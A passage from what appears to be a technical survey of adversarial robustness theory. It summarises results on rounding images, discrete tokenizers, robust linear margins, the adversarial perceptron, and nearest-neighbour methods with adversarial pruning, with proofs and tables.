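Rounding did not prevent overfitting on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training on images rounded to 50 codewords, the network withstood nearly every attack on its training images but no more than half of those on test images. Schmidt and colleagues had seen the same pattern without rounding, which suggests that this kind of rounding does little to reduce the number of examples needed.

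#### Proof for MNIST, up to a point

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. For rounded inputs, one can also compute a lower bound. Chen and colleagues listed every codeword that a perturbation could make nearest to each pixel. If the network gives the correct label for all combinations of these codewords, no attack within the limit can succeed on that image.

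At ε = 0.1, this procedure certified 96.4% of the 10,000 MNIST test images, more than the 94.2% that Chen and colleagues cite as the best earlier figure. It certified 25% at ε = 0.2 and only 4% at ε = 0.3. The rate fell almost entirely because more images had too many combinations to check. At ε = 0.3, this was true of about 96% of images, and the check found a wrong label for only 0.02%. The robust accuracy of the rounded network at ε = 0.3 therefore lies between 4% and the 97% it scored under attack.

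### Changing the data instead of the classifier

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both pixel distribution and content, and photographs of animals and vehicles are harder to classify than digits whatever their pixel values. To separate the two effects, Ding and colleagues altered the pixel distribution while keeping the pictures recognisable. They trained and tested on each altered dataset, so the experiments measure how hard the new data are rather than testing a defence.

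They made MNIST less binary by smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the larger of its own value and the average of its neighbourhood. This leaves grey borders around the strokes. They made CIFAR-10 more binary by saturation, which pushes each value away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1. Saturation level 2 leaves the image unchanged, level 8 moves a value of 0.6 to about 0.83, and level infinity makes every value 0 or 1. The table shows their results in per cent, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

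| Version of the data | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 and 1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
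| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 and 1 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Between the original CIFAR-10 and level 16, standard accuracy after ordinary training falls by about two points, while accuracy under attack after adversarial training rises by 36 points. The underlying images and labels are the same. Full rounding destroys information, as the drop to 80.3% shows, but classifiers can be made robust on the rounded images with almost no further loss of accuracy.

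Rounding CIFAR-10 images to two values gives much less robustness when the adversary perturbs the image before the rounding than after it. Ding and colleagues perturbed images that were already binary, so thresholding can undo the change, and got 80.0% standard accuracy and 79.7% under attack at ε = 8/255. Chen and colleagues retrained an adversarially trained network on rounded images and got 78.4% standard accuracy, but only 38.3% under attack at the same ε. Their adversary perturbs the original photograph, as it would against a deployed classifier, and can move mid-grey values across the boundary before the classifier rounds them.

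Fashion-MNIST shows the same effect. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 65.3% on the original pictures and 86.6% on outlines extracted by an edge detector, although an ordinary network found the outlines harder to classify (88.3% accuracy, against 92.7% on the originals). The effect also appears in provable robustness on MNIST. Using a training method that yields guarantees, Ding and colleagues obtained a certified robust error of 3% on rounded MNIST, compared with 37.7% on the original.

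Ding and colleagues also varied the number of training images, from 1,000 up to the full set. Because rounded MNIST and rounded CIFAR-10 behaved differently as the number grew, they concluded that making data binary does not determine its sample complexity. This is compatible with the theorem for binary data, which makes the standard and robust sample complexities equal but not necessarily small. On the full rounded CIFAR-10 training set, standard and robust accuracy are nearly equal, but both are only about 80%.

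Ding and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the change in robustness and rejected both. The first was that the limits of the pixel range leave less room to perturb saturated images, but letting the adversary exceed the range barely changed the results. The second was that saturation moves the classes further apart. To test this, they reduced the contrast of rounded MNIST until its average distance between classes equalled that of MNIST smoothed over 3 pixels. Accuracy under attack was 98.6% on the rounded images and 91.3% on the smoothed ones. The binary theory easily explains this difference. The reduced-contrast pixels still lie 0.41 from the midpoint, beyond the reach of an adversary with ε = 0.3, while smoothing puts some pixels right beside the midpoint.

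### Rounding learned features

Image models have since used rounding for reasons other than security. A discrete image tokenizer is a neural network that turns an image into a short sequence of entries from a learned codebook, much as a text tokenizer turns a sentence into numbered word pieces. Its encoder computes a list of vectors from the image, and the tokenizer rounds each vector to the nearest codebook entry. Systems that handle both text and images use these tokens to represent the image.

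Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that existing tokenizers do not absorb small perturbations, although in principle they could, since any two vectors with the same nearest entry give the same token. A classifier built on a tokenizer called UniTok had 67.3% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 0.0% under attack at ε = 2/255. The attack treats rounding as the identity when it computes gradients. A second attack ignores the labels and pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions. It was often nearly as damaging, except at small perturbations.

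The pixel experiments suggest why. Here the rounding comes after the encoder, which can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in its output, so a large distance between codebook entries doesn't guarantee a large distance between images. For another tokenizer, TiTok, attacks that failed to change the final answer still changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens on average.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues obtained robustness by retraining the encoder while keeping the codebook fixed. Their method penalises the distance between the new encoder's output on a perturbed image and the original encoder's output on the clean one, without using labels. Training at ε = 8/255 raised UniTok's ImageNet accuracy under attack at 2/255 to 40.3%, but lowered its standard accuracy to 58.3%. Token sequences also became stable under attack in the retrained TiTok models. So the rounding step can map a perturbed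 image to its original tokens once adversarial training has made the encoder stable, but the experiments do not isolate how much the rounding itself contributes. They also do not measure whether tokens reduce the number of training images needed for robustness. The theory of binary data would predict such a reduction only if perturbations left the tokens unchanged.

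## Linear classification when the classes have a margin

Thresholding requires most pixels to be nearly black or white, which is not true of colour photographs. Data may instead have a wide gap between examples with different labels, whatever values their coordinates take. The two-Gaussian model lacks this gap because its classes overlap. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly even under attack. They found that robust learning needs few extra examples when the gap is much larger than the adversary's perturbations. When the gap is barely large enough for such a classifier to exist, robust learning can need more examples than standard learning by a factor of order d.

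### Margins before and after the attack

Let r be the largest perturbation the adversary may use, measured in any ℓp norm with p above 1, such as Euclidean length or the sup norm. A distribution is linearly r-separable if some linear classifier has zero robust error at radius r. The lowest possible standard and robust errors are then both zero, so a learner makes errors only because it has too few examples.

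The margin γ of a distribution is the largest Euclidean distance that a separating hyperplane can keep from all the data. The aspect ratio ρ is the Euclidean diameter of the data divided by γ. The maximum-margin classifier picks the separating hyperplane farthest from the training points. Vapnik proved that its expected standard error after n examples is at most of order ρ²/n, regardless of the dimension d.

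For the robust version, Bhattacharjee and colleagues widen each data point into the ball of all its allowed perturbations. A hyperplane has zero robust error exactly when it separates the two widened classes. The robust margin γᵣ is the largest Euclidean distance such a hyperplane can keep from the widened data, and the robust aspect ratio ρᵣ is the widened diameter divided by γᵣ. After the widening, the usual Euclidean geometry applies whatever norm limits the adversary.

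The widening reduces the margin by an amount that depends on the norm. A Euclidean adversary can move each point at most r closer to any hyperplane, so γᵣ = γ − r. A sup-norm adversary can move each point up to r‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ closer to a hyperplane with weights w, and this distance lies between r and r√d. The hyperplane with the largest ordinary margin may therefore be a poor choice under a sup-norm attack.

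### Why a margin that is only just enough is expensive

This construction, which is not from the paper, shows why robust learning can need at least d examples on well-separated data. Inputs have 3,072 coordinates, one of which is shared by all examples. Each of the other 3,071 has a fixed sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, that the learner does not know. To generate an example, we draw a label y and one of these 3,071 coordinates at random, then put y in the shared coordinate, yσᵢ in the chosen one, and zeros elsewhere. The adversary may move each input by a Euclidean distance of 1.

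A single training example is enough for zero standard error. The weights w = yx give every fresh example a score of at least 1, because the shared coordinate always agrees with the label. The data have a diameter of about 2.83 and a margin just above 1, so the aspect ratio is below 3.

A robust linear classifier also exists. If it gives weight 1 to the shared coordinate and σᵢ/3,071 to each of the others, every example lies about 1.00016 from its hyperplane, slightly farther than the adversary can move it. But the learner needs the signs to find this classifier. Suppose no training example uses coordinate i. If σᵢ is +1, positive examples that use coordinate i have 1 there and 1 in the shared coordinate. If σᵢ is −1, negative examples that use it have 1 there and −1 in the shared coordinate. In either case the adversary can set the shared coordinate to zero, which makes the two inputs identical.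 Any classifier gives this input a single label, which is wrong for one of the two possible signs. The same happens with −1 in coordinate i, so any classifier, linear or not, has an expected robust error of at least one half on unseen coordinates.

After 3,071 examples, about 37% of the coordinates are still unseen, so the robust error is at least 18%. Reducing it to 1% takes at least 12,000 examples. The number is higher if hard examples are rare. If 96% of examples have 2y in the shared coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and only 4% follow the original pattern, robust learning needs at least 53,000 examples to reach 1% robust error, while standard learning still needs one.

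#### The general lower bound

Bhattacharjee and colleagues state the result for all dimensions and all the norms above. For every r, every limit above 20 on the aspect ratio, and every learning algorithm, there is a linearly r-separable distribution within that limit on which the algorithm's expected robust error is at least of order d/n. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin classifier has a standard error of at most order 1/n, because the aspect ratio is bounded by a constant.

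Their hard distributions consist of d parallel line segments of equal length, each starting on a different coordinate axis. Each segment has negative examples at one end, positive ones at the other, and a gap in between. An accurate hyperplane may cross each segment anywhere in its gap, which takes up between two-ninths and two-thirds of the segment. But the gaps are just wide enough for a hyperplane to withstand the attack, so a perfectly robust hyperplane must cross every segment at the exact centre of its gap. These d crossing points determine the hyperplane.

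To locate the centre of a gap, the learner needs examples near the gap's edges. With n examples, each segment gets about n/d of them, and the closest to an edge is typically about d/n of the segment's length away, so the learner knows each centre only to within a distance of that order. If its hyperplane crosses a segment off centre by some fraction of the segment's length, it makes robust errors on roughly that fraction of the segment's examples. Averaged over all segments, the robust error is of order d/n.

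The proof chooses the gap positions at random and bounds how accurately a learner can locate the gaps from the sample. The gap width needed for exact r-separability can depend on all the positions at once, so the width itself could give information about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by moving the gaps in groups of three so that the width stays constant. Given the sample, each group's position is then equally likely to be anywhere in some interval, independently of the other groups. Whatever crossing point the learner chooses, its expected distance from the true centre is at least a quarter of that interval's length.

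The proof establishes less than the theorem states. It assumes that the learner outputs a linear classifier and that n is "sufficiently large". Its conditions let the gap centres vary by no more than about d⁻³ of a segment's length, so a classifier that ignores the data and crosses every segment at its midpoint has a robust error of at most order d⁻³. The lower bound of order d/n can therefore hold only once n is of order d⁴, which is around 90 trillion examples for d = 3,072. This means the proof does not establish the rate at an ordinary target error such as 1%. The small example does give a requirement of order d divided by the target error, for Euclidean perturbations and for every learner.

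#### What worst-case theory adds

A lower bound of order d/n for linear classifiers already followed from worst-case theory. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that the VC dimension of linear classifiers stays at d + 1 when an adversary with any ℓp limit is present. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. But the hard distributions behind such a bound need not have a large Euclidean margin, so standard learning may be just as hard on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues contributed a family of distributions on which standard learning is provably easy and robust learning is not.

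Linear classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so by Montasser's worst-case guarantee, some learner has robust error at most of order d/n on every linearly r-separable distribution.

### Why the Gaussian analysis does not give this result

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare their lower bound with the one Dan and colleagues proved for Gaussian classes. Because Gaussian classes overlap, the comparison uses excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible. After n examples, excess error is roughly the lowest possible error times d/n, for both robust and standard error. The ratio of excess robust error to excess standard error is therefore about the ratio of the lowest robust error to the lowest standard error.

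For example, suppose the noise has unit variance, the class centres are at distance 6 from the origin, and the adversary can move each point a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The lowest standard error is about 1 in a billion and the lowest robust error about 290 in a billion, so the excess robust error is about 290 times the excess standard error. On linearly r-separable data both lowest errors are zero, so the ratio used in the Gaussian analysis is undefined, but the gap of order d remains.

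The difference remains even when the Gaussians are very far apart. If the lowest robust error is about 1/n, a sample of n points will probably look linearly r-separable. The Gaussian lower bound on excess robust error is then only about d/n², the product of 1/n and d/n. With d = 3,072 and a million examples, d/n² is about 3 in a billion, while d/n is 0.3%.

With Gaussian classes, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can point in different directions. Dan and colleagues' learner therefore estimates the class centre, subtracts the allowed perturbation that brings it closest to the origin, and builds its weights from the result. In their 50-dimensional simulation, the robust error of Schmidt and colleagues' averaging rule levelled off above the minimum as examples were added, because the rule converges to the most accurate classifier. On separated data, a perfectly robust hyperplane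 is also perfectly accurate, and the learner needs the extra examples only to position it more precisely.

### The extra examples can be unlabelled

If the learner needs extra examples only to position the hyperplane, it may not need their labels. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour proved this for general classes of classifiers in which at least one classifier has zero robust error (*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, 2022). They use a variant of the VC dimension that counts points only if the classifiers can label the points' entire perturbation sets in every possible way. For linear classifiers on the unit ball with Euclidean perturbations of size γ, this dimension is 1/γ², while the ordinary VC dimension is d + 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labelled examples needed is the smaller dimension divided by the target error. The learner also needs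 as many unlabelled examples as a robust learner would need if all its data were labelled.

Their method learns a classifier with low standard error from the few labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and runs a robust learner on the result. The first classifier's standard error is at most a third of the target. Its wrong labels can raise the lowest robust error on the relabelled data by up to a third of the target, and can make those data differ from the true distribution by up to another third. The robust learner's excess error accounts for the rest. In the small example above, a single labelled input gives a perfectly accurate classifier, which can then label thousands of other inputs correctly and so reveal the signs σᵢ.

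The reduction in labelled examples depends on the classes being separable. If the lowest robust error is η rather than zero, Attias and colleagues guarantee only a robust error of 3η plus the target. They also prove that reaching η plus the target can take as many labelled examples as ordinary supervised robust learning, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly.

### The adversarial perceptron

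When the robust margin is large, a simple algorithm learns a robust classifier without needing a number of examples proportional to d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapt the perceptron, a classic algorithm that corrects its weights whenever it misclassifies a training example. Their version corrects them whenever an attack succeeds:

1. Start with the weight vector w = 0.
2. Take the next training example (x, y) and find the allowed perturbation z of x with the lowest score y⟨w, z⟩. Under a sup-norm attack, this means subtracting r·y·sign(wᵢ) from each coordinate.
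3. If y⟨w, z⟩ is zero or less, replace w by w + yz. Otherwise, leave w unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every example has been used once, then return w.

The expected robust error is at most of order ρᵣ²/n. This has the same form as the standard bound for the maximum-margin classifier, with the robust aspect ratio in place of the ordinary one.

#### Counting the updates

The proof bounds the number of updates the algorithm can make, regardless of how many examples it sees. Suppose that a hyperplane through the origin with unit normal vector u achieves the robust margin, and that every widened point lies within distance R of the origin. Each update adds yz to w, where z is a widened point, so ⟨u, yz⟩ is at least γᵣ. After t updates, ⟨u, w⟩ is therefore at least tγᵣ.

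At the same time, the length of w grows slowly. An update changes the squared length of w by 2y⟨w, z⟩ + ‖z‖². The algorithm updates only when y⟨w, z⟩ is zero or less, so the squared length grows by at most R² each time, and after t updates the length is at most R√t. Since u has length 1, ⟨u, w⟩ cannot exceed the length of w. Together these bounds give tγᵣ ≤ R√t, and so

t ≤ R²/γᵣ².

For instance, with R = 5 and γᵣ = 1, the algorithm makes at most 25 updates. The argument works for any z in the perturbation ball, because every point in the ball is at least γᵣ from the ideal hyperplane.

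#### From updates to robust error

An averaging argument turns the limit on updates into a limit on robust error. The algorithm updates on an example exactly when its current classifier fails on some allowed perturbation of that example. Because the classifier has not seen the example before, the probability of an update equals the classifier's current robust error. Over n + 1 examples, these probabilities add up to the expected number of updates, which is at most R²/γᵣ². The average robust error of the n + 1 classifiers, from the initial one to the one trained on n examples, is therefore at most R²/(γᵣ²(n + 1)).

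This bound applies to the average classifier, and the last one could be worse. The proof therefore covers a variant that stops after a random number of examples, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues state the theorem for the version that uses all of them.

If the best hyperplane does not pass through the origin, the algorithm shifts the data so that one training point is at the origin, and adds a constant coordinate that the adversary cannot change. A hyperplane through the origin then separates the data. The extra coordinate can shrink the margin by a factor of √2 and lengthen the points by the same factor, so the bound grows by a factor of at most 4.

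### A worked example

The table ignores constant factors and uses a target error of 1%. The original data have a diameter of 8, and the adversary can move points by a Euclidean distance of 1, so the widened data have a diameter of 10. The number of examples is 100ρ² for standard learning with the maximum-margin classifier and 100ρᵣ² for robust learning with the adversarial perceptron.

| Ordinary margin | Robust margin | Examples for 1% standard error | Examples for 1% robust error |
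|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2,800 | 40,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 5,300 | 1,000,000 |

Reducing the ordinary margin from 2 to 1.1 makes the number of samples needed for standard learning about three times larger and the number needed for robust learning 100 times larger. The robust margin is the ordinary margin minus the attack size, so a small reduction in the ordinary margin can remove nearly all of the robust margin.

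The requirement of order d/n gives about 307,000 examples at d = 3,072, regardless of the margin. That is fewer than the million in the last row. The perceptron's guarantee is better only when the robust aspect ratio is below √d, or about 55, which here means a robust margin above 0.18. The constants are unknown and could change this comparison, so these figures don't predict how many examples a real learner would need.

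The small example with unknown signs has a robust margin of about 0.00016. This makes the perceptron's bound far too large to be useful, which is consistent with the thousands of examples that every learner needs there. The hard distributions in the proof of Bhattacharjee and colleagues have a robust margin of exactly zero, so the upper and lower bounds do not conflict.

### When the bound really is free of the dimension

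The perceptron's bound has no explicit d, but the robust aspect ratio ρᵣ can depend on d. A sup-norm attack widens each point into a cube whose opposite corners are 2r√d apart, so the widened diameter is at least 2r√d, which is about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. Therefore ρᵣ² is at least 4r²d/γᵣ². If r stays fixed, the bound grows at least in proportion to d unless the robust margin γᵣ grows as well.

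Two simple distributions, both with r = 0.5, illustrate the difference. In the first, every coordinate equals y times a fixed sign. The robust margin is 0.5√d and the widened diameter is 3√d, so the ratio is 6 in every dimension and, ignoring constants, 3,600 examples are enough for 1% robust error. In the second, the first coordinate equals y and the rest are zero. The robust margin is 0.5, but the widened diameter is √(d + 8), because the adversary can perturb the empty coordinates. At d = 3,072, the bound gives a sample size of about 1.2 million for the same error, four times as many as the d/n rate.

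That bound can be very loose. If the perceptron adds the unperturbed input at its first update, when all perturbations score zero, it gives weight only to the first coordinate and never needs another update. Bounds based on the sum of the absolute weights suit such data better. The Euclidean analysis counts perturbations in the empty coordinates, even though these don't affect a classifier that ignores those coordinates.

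### Kernel classifiers

A kernel classifier applies a fixed, usually nonlinear, map to the inputs and then classifies them linearly in the new space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The perceptron proof does not depend on the dimension, so it also works in that space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a kernel version of their algorithm and bound its expected robust error by order (ρᵣᴷ)²/n, where ρᵣᴷ is the robust aspect ratio of the widened data after the map.

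With a kernel, the worst perturbation no longer has a simple formula, so the algorithm has to search for it numerically, and the guarantee assumes the search succeeds. The map can also distort the perturbation balls, so a large margin between the original classes does not ensure a large robust margin after the map. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not extend the lower bound to kernels for a similar reason. The effect of a fixed radius r near the decision boundary is much less regular after the map than before it.

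## Separated classes and nearest-neighbour methods

A robust linear margin is a strong assumption for photographs, because one flat boundary must keep its distance from every image. A weaker condition requires only that the classes be far enough apart, and allows a boundary of any shape. A distribution is r-separated if any two points of different classes lie at least 2r apart. An adversary who can move each point by less than r then cannot make two points of different classes coincide. Two interlocking spirals can be r-separated, although no hyperplane separates them.

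### How far apart the classes of image datasets lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation of four image datasets. For each image, they recorded the sup-norm distance to the nearest training image with a different label, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, next to the attack size from the paper. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from nine broad classes.

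| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Attack size ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, so all four datasets are separated at the attack sizes in the table. MNIST is separated even at the larger ε of 0.3 that many other experiments use.

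The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two identical pictures, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and one very noisy image. For Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out three such pairs and two noisy images. With the identical pairs included, the smallest distance in both datasets would be zero. The measured distances are also only upper bounds on the separation of the underlying distributions, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues accept that the classes may come close as more images are added, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

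Separation in the sup norm is a weak condition. A separation of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 means that any cat and any dog differ by at least 0.212 in one of the 3,072 values, and the other values could be identical. That is enough to stop an adversary with ε = 0.031 from making the two pictures coincide, but it gives a learner little help in recognising a new cat. Ding and colleagues measured class distances in Euclidean length instead, because they found that the sup-norm distance between images is nearly always close to 1. Across the altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 they built, Euclidean class distance had a strong but imperfect positive correlation with robust accuracy. The original MNIST has a smaller class distance than one of its smoothed versions and is still slightly more robust.

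### Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists

Yang and colleagues prove that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at radius r. This classifier assigns an input x to the class whose set of possible inputs is nearest to x.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If x belongs to class y, its distance to X_y is zero and its distance to every other set is at least 2r. Moving x by at most r changes each distance by at most r, so X_y is then at most r away and the other sets are at least r away. X_y is therefore still the nearest set, apart from a possible tie at exactly r. If the separation of 0.212 measured on CIFAR-10 held for the whole distribution, a cat image perturbed by 0.031 would be at most 0.031 from the set of cats and at least 0.181 from the set of dogs.

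Yang and colleagues' classifier compares the functions fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ)/r. These are locally Lipschitz with constant 1/r, which means that near the data their values change by at most 1/r times the distance moved. Yang and colleagues therefore expected the outputs of robust networks to change slowly around the data, and mostly found this. On CIFAR-10, they estimated an average rate of change of 426 for an ordinarily trained network, which had 0% robust accuracy, and 13 for a network trained with TRADES, which had 48.6%. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images.

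The theorem proves that the classifier exists but does not bound the number of examples needed to find it. The construction uses the sets Xᵢ, which already determine the correct label of every possible input. Replacing each set with the training examples of that class gives the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, but the two classifiers agree in general only in the limit of infinite data. The theorem also holds for any arrangement of labels, including one where each isolated clump of data has an independent random label. The label of one clump then gives no information about the others, so a learner has to see an example from every clump.

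Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. They trained networks on the test images and reached accuracies under attack of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, so the networks were large enough to classify these images robustly. Networks that had not trained on the test images generalised poorly, as Schmidt and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10. The TRADES network that scored 48.6% on CIFAR-10 test images scored about 91% on its training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the test score to 52.3% and reduced the gap between training and test from 43 points to 26.

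### Which local methods converge to the robust classifier

In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) study whether any learner finds the robust classifier as data accumulate. Non-parametric methods classify an input by a vote of nearby training examples instead of fitting a fixed set of weights. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a method r-consistent if, with enough data, its robust accuracy at any radius slightly below r comes arbitrarily close to the best possible robust accuracy at r. The radius must be slightly smaller than r because, when classes are exactly 2r apart, no finite sample locates the midpoint exactly.

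Some classifiers label an input by a weighted vote of the training examples, with weights that add up to 1. Such a classifier achieves ordinary accuracy on separated data if the total weight of distant training examples in the vote at a typical input x shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the classifier is r-consistent if this happens simultaneously at every point within the adversary's reach of x. A perturbed input x′ lies less than r from x, and every example of the other class lies more than 2r from x, so every such example lies more than r from x′. Once the examples more than r from x′ hold less than half the weight, the vote at x′ gives the right label.

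Nearest-neighbour voting meets this condition when the number of voters k grows more slowly than the number of examples n. On separated data, k = 1 is enough. With enough examples, several will lie very close to x and also within r of x′.

A voting kernel classifier weights each example's vote by K(distance/h), where the bandwidth h shrinks as the sample size n grows. It is r-consistent if K(cu)/K(u) goes to zero as u grows, for every c above 1. The Gaussian kernel and any other kernel that decays faster than every inverse power of the distance meet this condition. Under it, the closest examples, however few, outvote all others as h shrinks.

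Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri illustrate the need for some such condition with a kernel that stops decaying at a short distance. Their kernel fails even without an adversary, because a 90% majority at one point outvotes the correct label at the other. A slowly decaying kernel is a better illustration. In this variant of their example, 10% of the data sit at −1 with label −1, 90% sit at +1 with label +1, and K(u) = 1/(1 + u). As the bandwidth h shrinks, the examples at −1 win the vote there, so the standard error goes to zero. At −0.7, the two groups are 0.3 and 1.7 away, and the ratio of their votes approaches 0.1/0.3 to 0.9/1.7, or 0.33 to 0.53. The wrong label wins there at every sample size, so an adversary that can move examples by 0.3 can always make the classifier mislabel the minority class. The robust error therefore stays at 10%, although the two classes lie 2 apart.

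#### Why histograms fail

A histogram classifier starts with a cube that contains all the data and repeatedly splits any cube with more than a set number of examples into 2^d equal smaller cubes. It then labels each cube by majority vote, or −1 if the cube is empty. With suitable limits on the number of examples per cube, its standard error converges to the lowest possible.

In the one-dimensional example of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, positive examples are uniform on the interval from 0 to 0.25 and negative ones are uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 1. The classes are 0.25 apart, so they are separated for r = 0.1. With enough data, the histogram has a cell from 0.25 to 0.5 that no example will enter, and its label is the default −1. An adversary can push any positive input above 0.15 into this cell. If the classes are equally likely, these inputs make up 20% of the data, so robust accuracy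 stays at 0.8 however many examples the learner collects. With a default of +1, the negative inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up 10% of the data, would be vulnerable instead.

More data can make a histogram classifier less robust. On a dataset of two interlocking half-moons separated by more than 0.2, the robust accuracy of 1-nearest neighbour at r = 0.1 converged to 1 as the training set grew, while the histogram's fell towards 0.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri attribute the fall to the histogram's cells shrinking as data is added, which leaves more and more positive inputs with an empty cell within distance r. Both methods are accurate in the limit on separated data, so standard accuracy does not reveal this difference in robustness.

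### Overlapping classes and adversarial pruning

When classes overlap, no classifier has perfect robust accuracy, and the classifier with the highest standard accuracy can be a poor goal for robust learning. Suppose that the probability of a positive label oscillates around one half, with a wavelength shorter than the attack radius r. The most accurate classifier switches labels with every oscillation, so the adversary can always change its answer, and its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust accuracy of about one half, because the adversary cannot change its answer.

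Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, define the r-optimal classifier and prove that no classifier has higher robust accuracy, which makes it the right target. It is built by choosing one region per class, with the regions at least 2r apart, to maximise the probability that a point falls in the region for its own class. The classifier then assigns each region's label to every point within r of that region.

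Their method, adversarial pruning, approaches this target from data. It finds the largest subset of the training examples in which any two with different labels lie at least 2r apart, then trains an ordinary non-parametric classifier on that subset. To find the subset, it draws a graph with one vertex per example and an edge between any two differently labelled examples less than 2r apart. The task is then to remove the fewest examples that leave no edges. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this exactly in time of order m√n for n examples and m edges. With three or more classes the exact problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

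For example, suppose positive examples are uniform on [0, 1], negative examples are uniform on [1, 2], and r = 0.1. The best classifier has its boundary near 1 and a robust error of 10%, because the adversary can push any input within 0.1 of the boundary across it. Pruning a large sample deletes about 10% of the examples, in a strip of width 0.2 near 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the remaining examples then has its boundary in the middle of the strip.

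Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that for two classes, pruning followed by nearest neighbours or a fast-decaying kernel classifier is r-consistent on every distribution, separated or not. In their test on noisy half-moons, they pruned at r = 0.1 and attacked at 0.09. Robust accuracy converged to 0.8 for nearest neighbours and 0.7 for the histogram.

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets with r = 0.3 and features scaled to run from 0 to 1. They measured the average sup-norm perturbation needed to change the classifier's answer on correctly classified test inputs, and divided it by the same figure for the classifier without a defence. A score above 1 therefore means that the defence helped. The scores for 1-nearest neighbour, tested with an attack that provably finds the smallest successful perturbation, include these:

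| Dataset | Smallest perturbation, no defence | Score with adversarial training | Score with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.035 | 0.83 | 4.69 |
| Half-moons | 0.058 | 1.05 | 2.78 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.070 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 5 | 0.075 | 0.83 | 1.19 |

Adversarial pruning scored above 1 on every dataset with all four kinds of classifier tested (1-nearest neighbour, 3-nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests). Adversarial training made 1-nearest neighbour less robust on eight of the nine datasets. An earlier pruning method by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, which keeps additional examples with confident labels, tied with adversarial pruning on four datasets and did worse on five. For decision trees, a method that chooses splits with the adversary in mind was a strong competitor, scoring 3.97 on MNIST against 1.32 for adversarial pruning.

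The score counts only correctly classified inputs, so it does not reflect any accuracy lost to pruning. For the two image datasets, Yang and colleagues first reduced each image to 25 coordinates by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and the adversary perturbed those coordinates instead of pixels. Pruning CIFAR-10 in pixel space at the usual attack size would remove no images, because no two training images with different labels are close enough together.

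### How many examples nearest neighbours need

Consistency is a statement about infinite data. If every class is separated and nearest neighbours converge to perfect robust accuracy, the open question is how many examples this takes. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give an upper bound. Suppose that all inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]^d and that some classifier has perfect robust accuracy against sup-norm perturbations of size δ. Then 37⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples are enough for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against perturbations of size δ/2. (The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.)

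Because a robust classifier exists, points of different classes lie at least 2δ apart. If a test point x has a training example within δ, that example must therefore have the same label as x. If the adversary moves x by up to δ/2, the example is still at most 1.5δ away, while every example of another class is at least 1.5δ away, so the nearest neighbour still has the right label.

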